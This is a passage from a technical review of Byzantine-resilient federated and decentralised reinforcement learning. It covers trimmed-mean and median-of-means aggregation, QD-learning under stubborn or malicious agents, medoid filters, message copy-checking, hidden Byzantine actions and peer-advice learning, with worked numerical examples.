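This depends on the corruption being confined to particular agents. Maity and Mitra (2025) studied a single learner that receives a false reward with probability $p$ at every step in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*. The learner also uses a trimmed mean and rejects estimates outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. Its error still includes a term of order $\sqrt{p}$ however much data it collects, and they prove that no other method can avoid this. The lone learner has no clean data to average, since about the same share of every batch is false. In the federation, each honest agent's average is free of corruption and gets more accurate with every step.

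### What the guarantee promises

Let $R$ be the largest reward and μ_min the lowest frequency with which any agent visits any state and action. Leaving out logarithms and a small start-up term, Maity and Mitra prove that with high probability the largest error in the final table is at most of order

$$\frac{R}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min} N T}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\mu_{\min} T}}\right).$$

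The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling error of $NT$ pooled samples, and the second is the harm from the corrupted agents.

The power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ has three sources. Targets can be as large as $R/(1-\gamma)$, which sets the scale of the noise. The error left after each round builds up over later rounds, which adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as it did for the constant bias. Finally, the number of rounds grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so each round gets less of the data, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$.

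The number of rounds barely depends on how much data the agents have. With 2,000 agents, a million steps each and γ = 0.7, it is 71 times a constant somewhat above 1. Exchanging tables every 50 steps would take 20,000 rounds.

Both terms shrink as $T$ grows, so corrupted agents can delay learning but can't stop the table from reaching $Q^*$. Under the bound, the benefit of partners also depends on the number of corrupted agents. The following table shows $1/\sqrt N + \varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where 1 corresponds to a lone learner's error.

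| Agents | One corrupted agent | A tenth of the agents corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
| 2,500 | 0.020 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.11 |

When one of N agents is corrupted, ε is 1/N, which is smaller than the sampling error of 1/√N. In a group of 100, the corrupted agent adds about a tenth to the sampling error. Up to about √N corrupted agents, or 45 among 2,000, add no more error than sampling does.

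When the corrupted share ε stays fixed as the group grows, the two error terms are equal at 1/ε² agents, or 10,000 for a share of 1%. Adding more agents beyond that can at most halve the error. The margin of Chen, Zhang and colleagues has the same form, so this trade-off is not specific to one method.

### Why no server can do much better

Maity and Mitra also prove that the corruption term is largely unavoidable. The proof uses a task with one state and one action, where the only unknown is the average reward $m$ and the true value is $m/(1-\gamma)$. The server sees every reward the agents report, which is more information than it gets in Robust Async-Fed-Q.

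Suppose two versions of this task have slightly different average rewards, so that some sequences of rewards are a little more likely in the first version and others in the second. In each version, the corrupted agents invent the sequences that are more likely in the other. If the difference between the versions is small enough, the corrupted agents can make the server receive the same mix of reports in both, so any estimate the server makes is wrong in at least one.

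For example, suppose that rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each agent observes 10,000 rewards, and each agent has a 10% chance of being corrupted. The corrupted agents can hide a difference of 0.0028 in average reward between the two versions. At γ = 0.99 the true values differ by 0.28, so in at least one version the server's error is at least 0.14 with a probability of at least one half. Adding agents doesn't lower this bound, because each agent's report has the same distribution in both versions.

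In general, the unavoidable error is of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\mu_{\min} T}}.$$

The factor μ_min in the lower bound comes from a second construction, in which the agents try the informative action only part of the time. The lower bound and the guarantee depend on ε, μ_min and $T$ in the same way, apart from logarithms. However, the guarantee scales with 1/(1 − γ) to the power 5/2, while the lower bound scales with it to the power 1. At γ = 0.99 these differ by a factor of 1,000, and it is not known how much of that gap a better method or a better proof could remove.

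### How large the group must be

The guarantee applies only to groups of at least

$$N \ge 2\log\frac{16\,T\,|S||A|}{\delta}$$

agents, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The trimmed mean can go wrong by chance, and the server applies it to every entry in every round, so the chance of failure each time has to be tiny. With a million steps per agent, 100 pairs of state and action, and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 49 agents. FedHQL's group of five is too small for any task, because even with one step and a single pair the formula requires at least six.

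The trimming rule itself requires many more agents. Maity and Mitra set the share ζ to $8\varepsilon + 24\log(4/\delta_1)/N$, where δ₁ is the tiny chance of failure allowed each time. The server cuts off a share ζ at each end, so ζ must be below one half or the lower threshold would be above the upper one. In the example with 49 agents, ζ would be more than 11. The rule needs more than 1,100 agents even if none are corrupted, and the corrupted share ε must be below 1/16 for a group of any size.

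The runs must also be long enough for every honest agent to visit every entry many times in each round. With γ = 0.9 and 100 entries that all agents visit equally often, this takes at least about 70 million steps per agent, and the minimum group then rises from 49 to 57. These numbers come from a worst-case proof, so smaller groups may well do fine. But the theorem does not cover a hospital network with a dozen members or a fleet of twenty robots.

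### Tests with thousands of agents

Maity and Mitra's simulations use far less data than the theorem requires, so they are separate evidence that the method works. On the grid world, the plain mean failed at every corrupted share they tried, down to 0.1%. The trimmed mean stayed stable, and its error remained around 0.01 with 1% of the agents corrupted. The two versions differed only in their aggregation rule, so that rule must account for the difference in results.

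They also varied the group size, using 100, 500 and 1,000 agents, while keeping 25 corrupted agents that each added 1,000. Under the plain mean, the bias formula predicts shifts of 833, 167 and 83, respectively. The trimmed version stayed near the true values and improved as the group grew. In the smallest group, a quarter of the agents were corrupted, so the 8ε term in the printed formula for ζ would alone be 2. The formula can't work there, so the simulation must have trimmed less than it prescribes.

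To see whether the type of attack mattered, they had five of 2,000 agents behave in four different ways:

- sending −1,000,000 for every entry;
- sending −10 times the honest agents' mean;
- sending the honest mean plus one standard deviation, which is hard to notice;
- trying both −1,000,000 and 1,000,000 for each entry and sending whichever did more damage at that moment.

The error curves were almost identical after the early rounds. This suggests that the trimmed mean limits the harm from extreme messages, since it pulls them all back to the same threshold. But five corrupted agents in 2,000 are too few for a demanding test. Even if all five sent values three standard deviations from the centre, they could move the average by less than 0.01 standard deviations, while chance moves it by about 0.02. Differences between attacks would be easier to see if a tenth of the agents were corrupted.

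More data per agent reduced the error, as the theory predicts. The error fell by about a factor of ten when each agent took 64,000 steps per round instead of 500. With the total amount of data fixed, adding rounds reduced the error up to about 40 rounds. Beyond that, the error rose because each round had too little data.

In another test, agents walked through a ring of six states with two actions, so each step depended on the one before. Of these agents, 0.25% each sent the honest mean shifted by one standard deviation. Increasing the group from 1,600 to 4,800 agents lowered the error by 28%, from 0.0373 to 0.0269, whereas the 1/√N rule predicts a 42% drop.

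The proof for such walks has each agent keep only one step in every 140, so that the kept steps are nearly independent. In practice, with 8,400 steps per agent, the error was 4.98 when agents did this, compared with 0.0215 when they kept every step. Keeping one in 140 left each agent with two usable steps per round for 12 entries, so it had no data on 84% of the entries and sent 0 for each of those. Honest agents without data can then outvote those with data, and a trimmed mean makes this worse by treating the minority with data as outliers. The theorem avoids the problem only by requiring enough steps that every honest agent has data.

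Finally, Maity and Mitra tested four small, standard tasks from Gymnasium, a public collection of environments: crossing a slippery frozen lake, walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing blackjack. Each agent received one sample of every relevant entry in each of 120 rounds, and the corrupted agents used the adaptive attack from the list above. The left half of the table shows the largest error with 0.25% of the agents corrupted, and the right half shows it with 3,200 agents.

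| Task | 1,600 agents | 4,800 agents | None corrupted | 1% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Frozen lake | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Taxi | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Blackjack | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On the cliff and frozen-lake tasks, tripling the number of agents roughly halved the error, a slightly larger reduction than the 1/√N rate would give. In blackjack the error stopped falling at 2,400 agents, and in the taxi task it was lowest at 3,200. In all four tasks, 4,800 agents with 1% corrupted had a smaller error than 1,600 agents with none, so within this range the benefit of extra agents outweighed the harm from the corrupted ones.

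The test results don't include how well the agents played. This matters most for the frozen lake, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the far side and slips make success uncertain. At γ = 0.9 the starting position has a value of only about 0.07. An error of 0.10 could therefore exceed the value of some states and might change which action looks best there.

### Median of means

*Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, an earlier conference paper by Maity and Mitra, presented a simpler method called Robust Fed-Q. It also freezes the table and makes a single update per round, but the server combines messages by the median of means, and every agent can sample any state and action it chooses. Each agent uses its samples to estimate the probabilities of the possible next states, then calculates its targets from those probabilities.

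To take the median of group averages, the server needs at least eight groups for every corrupted agent, so that corrupted agents appear in at most an eighth of the groups. When there are many corrupted agents, the groups are small and their averages are noisy.

For example, 10,000 agents of which 1% are corrupted must be split into at least 800 groups of about 12. The standard deviation of a group average is 0.29 times that of a single message. If the corrupted agents push 100 of the 800 averages far to one side, the median moves by about 0.05 standard deviations of a single message. The corresponding figure for the trimmed mean is 0.03. With one agent in 10,000 corrupted, the figures are 0.005 and 0.0004, so the relative difference grows as corruption becomes rarer.

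The guarantee for Robust Fed-Q therefore contains √ε, where ε is the corrupted share of agents, while the later guarantee contains ε. The Robust Fed-Q guarantee is thus much weaker in large groups. With one bad agent among N, √ε is 1/√N, which is as large as the sampling error. Under this guarantee, adding agents helps little beyond about 1/ε of them, compared with 1/ε² under the later one. If 1% of agents are corrupted, these limits are about 100 and 10,000 agents.

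Its conditions are also strict, requiring a corrupted share below 1/16 and, in the earlier example with a million steps and 100 entries, about 1,600 agents. The simulations met neither condition, with 10% of the agents corrupted in groups of 50, 500 and 1,000. Robust Fed-Q still came close to the true values and did better with more agents. Under the plain mean, if 10 of 1,000 agents were corrupted and each added 10,000, values would shift by 200 at γ = 0.5, in a task where no true value exceeds 2.

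### Enough agents for every state

The main guarantee divides by μ_min, which is zero if even one agent never visits some entry, so the guarantee doesn't apply in that case. Woo and colleagues needed only the group as a whole to visit every entry, because all their agents were reliable. That condition isn't enough here, since the only agent that visits an entry may be the unreliable one.

Maity and Mitra therefore call the agents that can visit an entry its source agents, and require that at most a fraction ε of each entry's source agents are corrupted, where ε is below one half. If up to $f$ agents in the whole group may be corrupted, and they could be any of the agents, every entry needs at least $2f+1$ source agents. Three are enough for one corrupted agent because the two honest ones form a majority. If an entry has only two source agents and they disagree, the server can't tell which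 one is right.

Even if most agents in a group are honest, most of those estimating a particular entry may be corrupted. If a tenth of a large group is corrupted and each entry has five source agents chosen at random, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupted is about 0.9%. In a table with 5,000 entries, around 43 would have a corrupted majority, and bootstrapping could spread their errors to other states. With 25 source agents per entry, the chance that any of the 5,000 has a corrupted majority is below one in a thousand. These figures assume that corrupted agents can't choose which entries they cover.

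When the trimmed mean is applied only to each entry's source agents, the guarantee has the same form as before, but the number of source agents of the least covered entry replaces $N$, and the lowest visit frequency among source agents replaces μ_min. Each entry needs at least as many source agents as the whole group needed before, which is 49 in the example. If some entry in a group of 500 agents has only 100 source agents, the group has the guarantee of a group of 100, so its sampling error is about 2.2 times larger than if every agent visited every entry.

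In simulations, Maity and Mitra raised the number of agents from 250 to 2,000 and the number of source agents per entry from 50 to 400. The error fell steadily even though 2% of the agents sent −1,000,000. No agent had to visit the whole environment.

A designer can arrange this overlap by assigning each entry to several agents and having each agent regularly explore its assigned entries. To do so, an agent must keep returning to the assigned states and have some chance of taking every assigned action there. The server needs to know the assignments in advance, because if agents could declare which entries they cover, corrupted agents could all claim the same rarely visited entry and outnumber its honest source agents.

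## Networks without a server

A server receives every report about an entry, so it can compare them and remove outliers. Many groups have no server. Robots may be in radio range of only a few others, and cooperating companies may not agree on who should run one. Each agent can then compare only its neighbours' reports, and an unreliable agent's estimates can spread to agents that have no direct contact with it.

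### Mixing and learning

The standard method is consensus, or repeated averaging with neighbours. In QD-learning, which Kar, Moura and Poor published in 2013, agent $i$ updates its value for a state and action by

$$Q_i \leftarrow Q_i + w\sum_{j}(Q_j - Q_i) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a') - Q_i\Big],$$

where $j$ runs over the agent's neighbours. The middle term pulls the estimate towards the neighbours' estimates with a mixing weight $w$. The last term is the ordinary Q-learning update, which pulls the estimate towards the agent's own evidence with a learning rate α.

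Work on these networks usually assumes that the agents share one environment, that each receives a private reward, and that they aim to maximize the team's average reward. A traffic light, for example, may measure only the queue at its own junction. Sharing reduces noise, but it also gives each agent information about the others' rewards, which it can't observe itself. Without that information, an agent can't learn the team's best policy, even with unlimited data of its own.

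Suppose three agents all exchange values, with $w$ = 1/3, so that mixing alone would give each of them the average of all three. From their private evidence alone, they would value an action at 16, 7 and 7, so its value to the team is the average, 10. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the agents settle at 10.5, 9.7 and 9.7. With α = 0.01, all three settle within 0.1 of 10. The smaller the learning rate is relative to the mixing weight, the more closely the agents agree on the team's average. A shrinking learning rate also averages out the randomness in rewards. For both reasons, the proofs that such methods converge require the learning rate to fall towards zero while mixing stays relatively strong.

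### One agent that never moves

Now suppose that two of the three agents are honest and have evidence of 10, while the third always reports 0 and ignores the others. With mixing alone, the honest agents' values fall from 10 to 6.7, 4.4, 3.0 and on towards 0, because each round replaces an honest agent's value $x$ with $(x + x + 0)/3$.

Evidence slows this down but doesn't stop it. Each round, the stubborn agent pulls an honest value towards 0 with strength 1/3, and the evidence pulls it towards 10 with strength α. The two pulls balance at

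$$x = \frac{10\,\alpha}{\alpha + 1/3}.$$

With α = 0.1 the honest agents settle at about 2.3, and with α = 0.01 at about 0.3. Shrinking the steps, which normally ensures convergence, therefore lets the agent that never moves control the result. Repeated mixing gives the bad agent almost all of the influence, whereas a server that takes a plain average once would have given it only a third, and the result here would have been 6.7.

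The mixing weight can shrink too, but the learning rate must shrink faster. If the learning rate falls as 1/k, where k is the number of visits, and the mixing weight falls roughly as 1/√k, the honest agents' estimates in the example are about 1 after 100 visits and about 0.1 after 10,000. Being farther from the stubborn agent also gives little protection. If the three agents form a line with the stubborn agent at one end, only the middle agent receives its zeros. At α = 0.01, the middle agent's estimate still settles at 0.56 and the far agent's at 0.83, and both values approach 0 as α shrinks.

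*Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning* (Xie, Mou and Sundaram, 2021) proves that in any connected network running QD-learning, if one agent keeps its values fixed, every other agent's values converge to them. The agent need not be malicious, since frozen software or a broken receiver can leave it able to send values but not receive them, with the same effect.

### An agent that makes the others serve its goal

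*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies an agent that ignores its neighbours and learns only from its own rewards. The agents use an actor-critic method, and each has its own policy, critic and model of the team's average reward. Every agent observes the state and everyone's actions, but only its own reward. Normally, after every step, an agent adjusts its critic and reward model to fit its own reward, sends the parameters to its neighbours and adopts a weighted average of the parameters it receives. This spreads information about everyone's rewards without any agent disclosing its own.

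The malicious agent does all of this except the averaging. Figura and colleagues prove that every honest agent's critic and reward model then converge to those that fit the malicious agent's rewards alone. The honest agents keep improving their policies, but they now improve them for the malicious agent's rewards. If each honest agent gets 10 for left and 8 for right, while the malicious agent gets 0 for left and 1 for right, everyone comes to value left at 0 and right at 1. The honest agents then choose right, as the malicious agent prefers, even though it never sent an extreme number. The proof covers linear models, a network that is connected on average, and policies that change much more slowly than the critics.

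The simulation used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Five agents moved around a 6×6 grid, each trying to reach its own target cell. An agent's reward was lower the farther it was from its target and the more collisions it had. All five could communicate, and an honest agent gave each of the five a weight of one fifth when averaging. After 200 training episodes without an attack, every agent reached its target. When one agent skipped the averaging, it quickly learned a nearly optimal policy and was the only one to reach its target. The other four did much worse than before.

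The malicious agent's reward didn't depend on where the others ended up, as long as they stayed out of its way, so the critics they copied didn't assign higher values to moving toward their own targets. Each agent could probably have learned most of this task alone, because its reward depended mostly on its own position. Figura and colleagues didn't test agents that learned alone, which would have shown how much worse the agents did with the shared critic.

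### Why no exact method is safe

Xie and colleagues show that detecting agents that refuse to average is not enough. If a method always finds the team's best policy when every agent is honest, a liar can follow it exactly while pretending to have different rewards. For example, if left earns two honest agents 10 each and right earns them 8 each, the third agent can behave as if left earned it 0 and right earned it 5. The totals are then 20 for left and 21 for right, so the group chooses right, which would be best if the third agent's pretended rewards were real. An honest agent could have had those rewards, so the others can't detect the lie from the messages.

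The argument depends on rewards being private and differing between agents. When all agents face the same task, as in federated Q-learning, an agent whose values stay far from everyone else's either has little experience or is faulty. When rewards may differ, it could be an honest agent with unusual rewards. A method that resists liars must therefore sometimes ignore honest agents, and it can't always find the exact optimum. Xie and colleagues settle for a policy that is nearly optimal for the honest agents as a group.

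### Discarding extreme neighbours

Their method, resilient QD-learning, changes only the mixing step. Suppose at most $F$ of any honest agent's neighbours are Byzantine. For each state and action, the agent discards the $F$ highest of the neighbours' values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the $F$ lowest values below its own, then mixes with the values that remain. In the stubborn example with $F$ = 1, each honest agent discards the 0 and stays at 10.

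Byzantine agents can still send moderate values that pass the filter. If such a value is above the receiving agent's own, the agent has discarded $F$ values at least as high. At most $F$ of its neighbours are Byzantine, and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one discarded value came from an honest neighbour. The false value therefore lies between the agent's own value and that neighbour's, and mixing with it has the same effect as giving those two honest agents different weights. Byzantine agents can thus change how much each honest agent counts, but can't pull the group outside the range of the honest agents' values.

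The filter also discards honest values, and in a sparse network it can leave an agent with none of its neighbors' values. Suppose honest agents A and B hold 12 and 8, and a single liar communicates with both. The liar sends 100 to A and 0 to B. A discards the 100 and B's 8, which is the lowest value below A's own. B discards the 0 and A's 12, so each agent learns alone. The same attack fails in a network of five agents all linked to one another, where two honest agents hold 12 and two hold 8. Each honest agent discards the liar's value and one value from the other honest group, but keeps that group's second value.

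In general, the network must be $(2F+1)$-robust, which means that of any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with $2F+1$ or more neighbours outside its own group. Since an agent discards at most $2F$ values, that agent keeps at least one value from outside, and the two groups can't stay stuck on different answers. A fully connected network meets the condition if it has at least $4F+1$ agents, which means five agents for $F = 1$ and nine for $F = 2$. Large networks don't need to be fully connected, because a robust network stays robust when each newcomer links to at least $2F+1$ existing members. The limit $F$ applies to each neighbourhood separately, so a large network can contain many more than $F$ Byzantine agents if they are spread out.

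Xie and colleagues state that every honest agent's table then ends up within a distance $D$ of the best table for the honest group. $D$ is the largest difference between any two honest agents' optimal tables, meaning the tables each would learn if only its own reward mattered. If the values of the actions in a state differ by at least $2D$, errors of this size can't reverse their order, so every honest agent finds the best action.

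This limit is too optimistic when honest agents are rewarded for different things. Suppose that left always earns one agent 1 and the other 0, that right does the reverse, and that γ = 0.99. The first agent's own optimal values are 100 for left and 99 for right, and the second agent's are 99 and 100, so $D$ is 1. But no choice earns the two more than 0.5 a step on average, so both actions are worth 50 to the team. By the same theorem, the learned values end up between the lowest and highest entries in the honest agents' own tables, here 99 and 100, so they can't be within 1 of 50.

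A looser limit that Xie and colleagues also mention does hold here. It is the largest difference between honest agents' average rewards for the same action, divided by 1−γ. In the left/right case the limit is 100, which is too large to guarantee anything. If the honest agents' rewards never differ by more than 0.01, the limit is 1, and the filter finds the best action wherever the actions' values are at least 2 apart. If all honest agents have the same rewards, the limit is 0 and they learn the exact values. The filter is therefore a good defence when agents share a task but a weak one when their interests conflict.

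Xie and colleagues also assume that a central controller picks the actions and that all agents observe them, so a Byzantine agent can do harm only through its messages. Their paper has no simulations.

### Picking the most central message

When values come from neural networks, agents exchange thousands of parameters instead of table entries. Filtering each parameter separately can combine pieces of several networks into one that works worse than any of them. Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, treat each message as a single point instead. The medoid is the message with the smallest total distance to all the others, much like the choice that Krum makes at a server. The soft-medoid is an average in which message $x_i$ has a weight proportional to

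$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert\Big),$$

where the temperature τ sets how sharply the weights favour central messages. A very low temperature gives the medoid, and a very high one gives the plain average.

For messages of 10, 11 and 0, the total distances to the other messages are 11, 12 and 21, so the medoid is 10. The soft-medoid is 10.3 at τ = 1 and 8.8 at τ = 10, while the plain average is 7. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that both rules keep an agent's parameters bounded, however extreme the false messages, as long as most of its neighbourhood, including the agent itself, is healthy. This is a weaker guarantee than that of resilient QD-learning, because bounded parameters can still be bad.

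In the experiments, eight agents learned in separate copies of two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and running. An attacker who knew everything about the system altered agent 6's messages to try to make agent 0 learn a harmful policy. This is easy when agent 0 takes a plain average. If the attacker wants to move agent 0's value from 10 to 9, and the other two values in the average are both 10, the altered message only has to be 7. When agent 0 takes the median instead, the false value must itself be the median, so the attacker has to work in smaller steps, and the attack did less damage.

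The soft-medoid earned the group the highest average reward with and without attacks, while the plain medoid got worse under attack. However, the attacks targeted the average and the median, and Bhowmick and colleagues leave attacks designed against their own rules to future work. Their network was also hard for any such rule because half of the agents had just one neighbour. An agent with one neighbour compares only two messages, its own and its neighbour's, and their total distances are equal. The medoid is then a tie, and the soft-medoid is the plain average. An agent needs at least two neighbours for one message to be more central than the others.

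### Checking copies of the same message

*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) proves that every agent's values converge to the exact team optimum despite attacks. The guarantee depends on assuming that every agent is honest and that the attacker can only alter or drop messages in transit. The attacker may tamper with up to $F$ links in each round of communication and can choose different links each time. Despite the word "Fully" in the title, the result doesn't cover networks in which an agent itself is unreliable.

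Each agent sends its value to its neighbours, which pass on what they received. An agent thus gets many copies of the same value by different routes, and accepts the value only if at least $3F+1$ copies are identical. The attacker can corrupt at most $3F$ copies. Tampering with a link can corrupt messages in both directions, so up to $2F$ agents receive a false value in the first round and pass it on unchanged. In the second round the attacker can corrupt $F$ more copies.

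Two agents that use each other's values must have at least $6F+1$ common neighbours, counting a direct link as one, so that enough true copies survive. With $F = 1$ this means seven, of which the attacker can spoil three, leaving the four identical copies that the rule requires. The accepted exchanges must also connect the whole group. Any two agents with fewer than $6F+1$ common neighbours must have none at all. Otherwise, the attacker could make one agent accept the other's values but not the reverse. One-sided exchanges give some agents more weight than others in the final average, which is also how the discarding filter introduces its error.

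Lee and Panagou build a suitable network around a core of $6F+1$ agents, each linked to every other agent, which requires many links. In the simulation, with ten agents and $F = 1$, the network had 42 of the 45 possible links. However, a designer can check the condition quickly even for a large network, whereas there is no known efficient way to check whether a network is $(2F+1)$-robust.

The ten simulated agents had to complete six tasks in order, choosing a pair of robots for each. The costs depended on the task and the pair. In each round, the attacker replaced the messages on one random link with the number 10,000. The copy-checking method found the best pair for all six tasks. The discarding filter chose a wrong pair for four of them, although the network was more robust than the filter requires.

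The kind of task probably explains much of this. A given pair has a nonzero cost for at most two of the ten robots. The few agents that know the cost are therefore the outliers, and the filter discards the highest values first. As in the lone discoverer's problem, honest agents lose their influence because only they have the information. Lee and Panagou ran the filter only under attack, so it is unclear how many of the four errors it would have made without one.

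*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026) extends the idea to actor-critic learning. Agents now check copies of critic and reward-model parameters. The designer chooses a number $r$ above $2F$. Any two agents must then have either at least $r$ common neighbours or at most $r-2F-1$, and an agent accepts parameters that arrive in $r-F$ identical copies. With $F = 1$, three common neighbours are enough instead of seven, and the same core design needs 24 links for a group of ten instead of 42. Part of this reduction comes from assuming a weaker attacker, who can corrupt only $F$ transmissions per step across both rounds combined.

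For linear models, Lee and Panagou prove that the critics and reward models converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. Earlier filters guarantee only that they end up near those limits. The policies converge to the kind of locally stable point that actor-critic methods normally reach, which need not be the best policy. Their proof allows the attack to follow any pattern over time, whereas some earlier proofs require the attacker's behaviour to settle down.

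In the simulation, ten agents with small neural networks learned to form a circle around a landmark. One or two links were corrupted, and the communication network changed every 20 episodes. Over 10,000 episodes and five random seeds, the method's rewards matched those of an unattacked group. A trimmed mean, a projection-based defence and a method with no defence all earned visibly less. Neither paper's simulations include digital signatures, which would also let a receiver recognise an altered message, without any common neighbours. Signatures wouldn't restore messages that an attacker drops, but a learner can usually wait for the next one.

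Neither method protects against an unreliable agent. The agent that always reports 0 sends the same 0 to everyone, so all copies agree, and every honest agent accepts the value and lowers its own estimates. The same would happen with honest but badly configured agents like the one in FedHQL, because copy-checking verifies who sent a number but not whether the number is right. Lee and Panagou acknowledge this limit and describe exact learning in the presence of Byzantine agents as impossible in general. In a real network, where both links and agents may fail, copy-checking would have to be combined with a filter, which would reintroduce the filter's error.

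### Harm through actions

Xie and colleagues' controller and Lee and Panagou's honest agents both exclude the direct harm that an unreliable agent's actions can do in a shared environment. Sun and Wang's *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (August 2026) studies this case by itself. A central policy announces a planned action for every member of a team, but some unknown members are Byzantine and may secretly do something else. The learner observes the state, its own plan and the team's reward, but never the actions the members actually took.

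Here the learner observes true rewards and states, and there are no messages to filter. Its goal is a policy that earns as much as possible even if the Byzantine members respond in the most damaging way. Sun and Wang call the return that a policy can guarantee in this worst case its security value.

How the team should act depends on what the Byzantine members know. If they learn the plan before they act, the team can do no better than to fix one action for each state and time step. If they must act without knowing the plan, the team may need to choose at random. Suppose a team can send supplies by either of two roads, and a Byzantine member can block one of them. If that member knows the plan, it blocks the chosen road every time. If it doesn't, a team that picks a road at random gets through half the time, while a team that always uses the same road may never get through.

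A Byzantine member that behaves well most of the time is the hardest to learn about. Suppose that both roads earn the team 1, but that on one of them the Byzantine member could cause a crash and reduce the reward to 0. As long as it chooses not to, every trip earns 1, and the learner's records look the same whichever road is dangerous. Whether the learner picks one road or alternates between them, it will take the dangerous road at least half the time in at least one of the two cases. Sun and Wang use an example of this kind to prove that no algorithm can guarantee security from such records, even if it knows which member is Byzantine.

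A policy's shortfall in security therefore has two parts. The first is the gap between the best security value and what the team earned. The second, the response gap, is the difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned under the worst response. The algorithm makes the average of the first part shrink towards zero, however the Byzantine members behave and without identifying them. The learner cannot remove the response gap, but it is zero if the Byzantine members always do their worst, so learning is easier against them than against attackers that sometimes hold back.

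The guarantee is far from practical use. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ possible joint actions, the total of the first part is at most of order $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the theorem's constants, a team of two members with two actions each, ten states and ten steps per episode would need more than 80 billion episodes before the bound became tighter than one that every policy already satisfies. $A$ also grows exponentially with the size of the team, so ten members with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. The algorithm also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method, and they report no simulations in the main text.

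## Agents that learn whose advice to follow

Agents that filter their neighbours' values compare those values with one another, so they can discard a correct value because it is unusual. An agent can also judge a peer by following its suggestion and recording what happens. This method suits action advice, in which the peer recommends an action instead of sending a value.

In the left/right example, pooling values made the good agents' estimates less accurate. If the fifth agent recommends going right instead of sharing its values, a good agent that follows the advice earns 8 instead of 10 once. Its estimates stay accurate because the Q-learning target assumes the best next action, no matter who suggested the current one.

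### Three ways to weight a peer

Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, built a group on this principle. All the agents start as novices and learn at the same time, each in its own copy of the environment. At every step an agent sends its current state to the others, and each replies with the action it would take there. The agent then picks one of the suggestions, its own included. Agent $i$ follows agent $j$ with probability

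$$\frac{e^{v_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives agent $j$. The temperature τ falls during training, so agents try everyone's advice at first and later favour the peers with the highest weights. Choosing an adviser is thus a bandit problem whose payouts change as the peers learn.

Derstroff and colleagues calculate the weights in three ways:

- **Critic.** The weight is agent $i$'s own estimate of the suggested action, $v_{ij} = Q_i(s, a_j)$.
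- **Trust.** Agent $i$ keeps a personal record of each peer. After following agent $j$ it receives a reward $r$, reaches a state $s'$ and updates
$$v_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,v_{ij} + \rho\,\big[r + \gamma Q_i(s',a')\big],$$
where $a'$ is the action it would itself take in $s'$ and ρ is the trust rate.
- **Leaderboard.** The update is the same, but the agents pool their experiences and share one weight for each peer.

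An agent's own critic is unreliable early in training because its estimates are still close to random. A novice may reject an expert's suggestion of the best action because the novice's critic happens to rate another action higher. More training doesn't fully solve this in tasks with a fixed list of actions. A Q-learner's own suggestion is the action that its critic rates highest, so the critic can't rate a peer's suggestion higher. The critic also rates only the suggestion, so the agent learns nothing about the peer who made it.

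An agent's trust in a peer changes with the results of following that peer. Suppose γ = 0.9, the trust rate ρ is 0.99, as in the experiments, and agent 1 has a trust of 4 in both agent 2 and agent 3. Agent 1 follows agent 2, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state that it values at 10. The result is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so its trust in agent 2 becomes 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.94. Later, from a worse position, it follows agent 3, earns 1 and reaches a state that it values at 3. The result is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and its trust in agent 3 becomes about 3.7. At a temperature of 1, agent 1 would now follow agent 2 about 500 times as often as agent 3.

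Agent 2 may lead only because it gave its advice in a good position. Derstroff and colleagues therefore also test a version that subtracts the value agent 1 assigns to its own choice in the same state. If that value was 10.5 in the good position and 3 in the bad one, agent 2 scores −0.5 and agent 3 scores +0.7, so agent 3 now leads.

### Honest, hostile and random advice

The main tests used this subtraction and an equal mix of all three weights, each scaled to between −1 and 1. Groups of four agents learned to control simulated robots, and other groups learned to cross a square room to a goal on its edge. The table gives the average reward over all of training, which depends on how fast the agents learn as well as how good their final policy is.

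| Task | Learning alone | Random choice among suggestions | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,129 | 9,014 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 1,970 | 2,160 |
| Ant | 2,694 | 2,109 | 2,459 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,483 | 2,123 |
| Room, 21×21 | 46 | 68 | 72 |
| Room, 27×27 | 32 | 69 | 58 |

Agents that picked a suggestion at random did better than agents with learned weights on three of the six tasks. On the four robot tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 100, lone agents averaged 59.7, agents that chose at random 65.0, and agents with learned weights 67.1. Among honest peers, most of the gain over lone agents therefore came from having several suggestions to try. Agents that used only personal trust, with the subtraction, averaged 62.6, less than agents that chose at random. These averages come from five runs each, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

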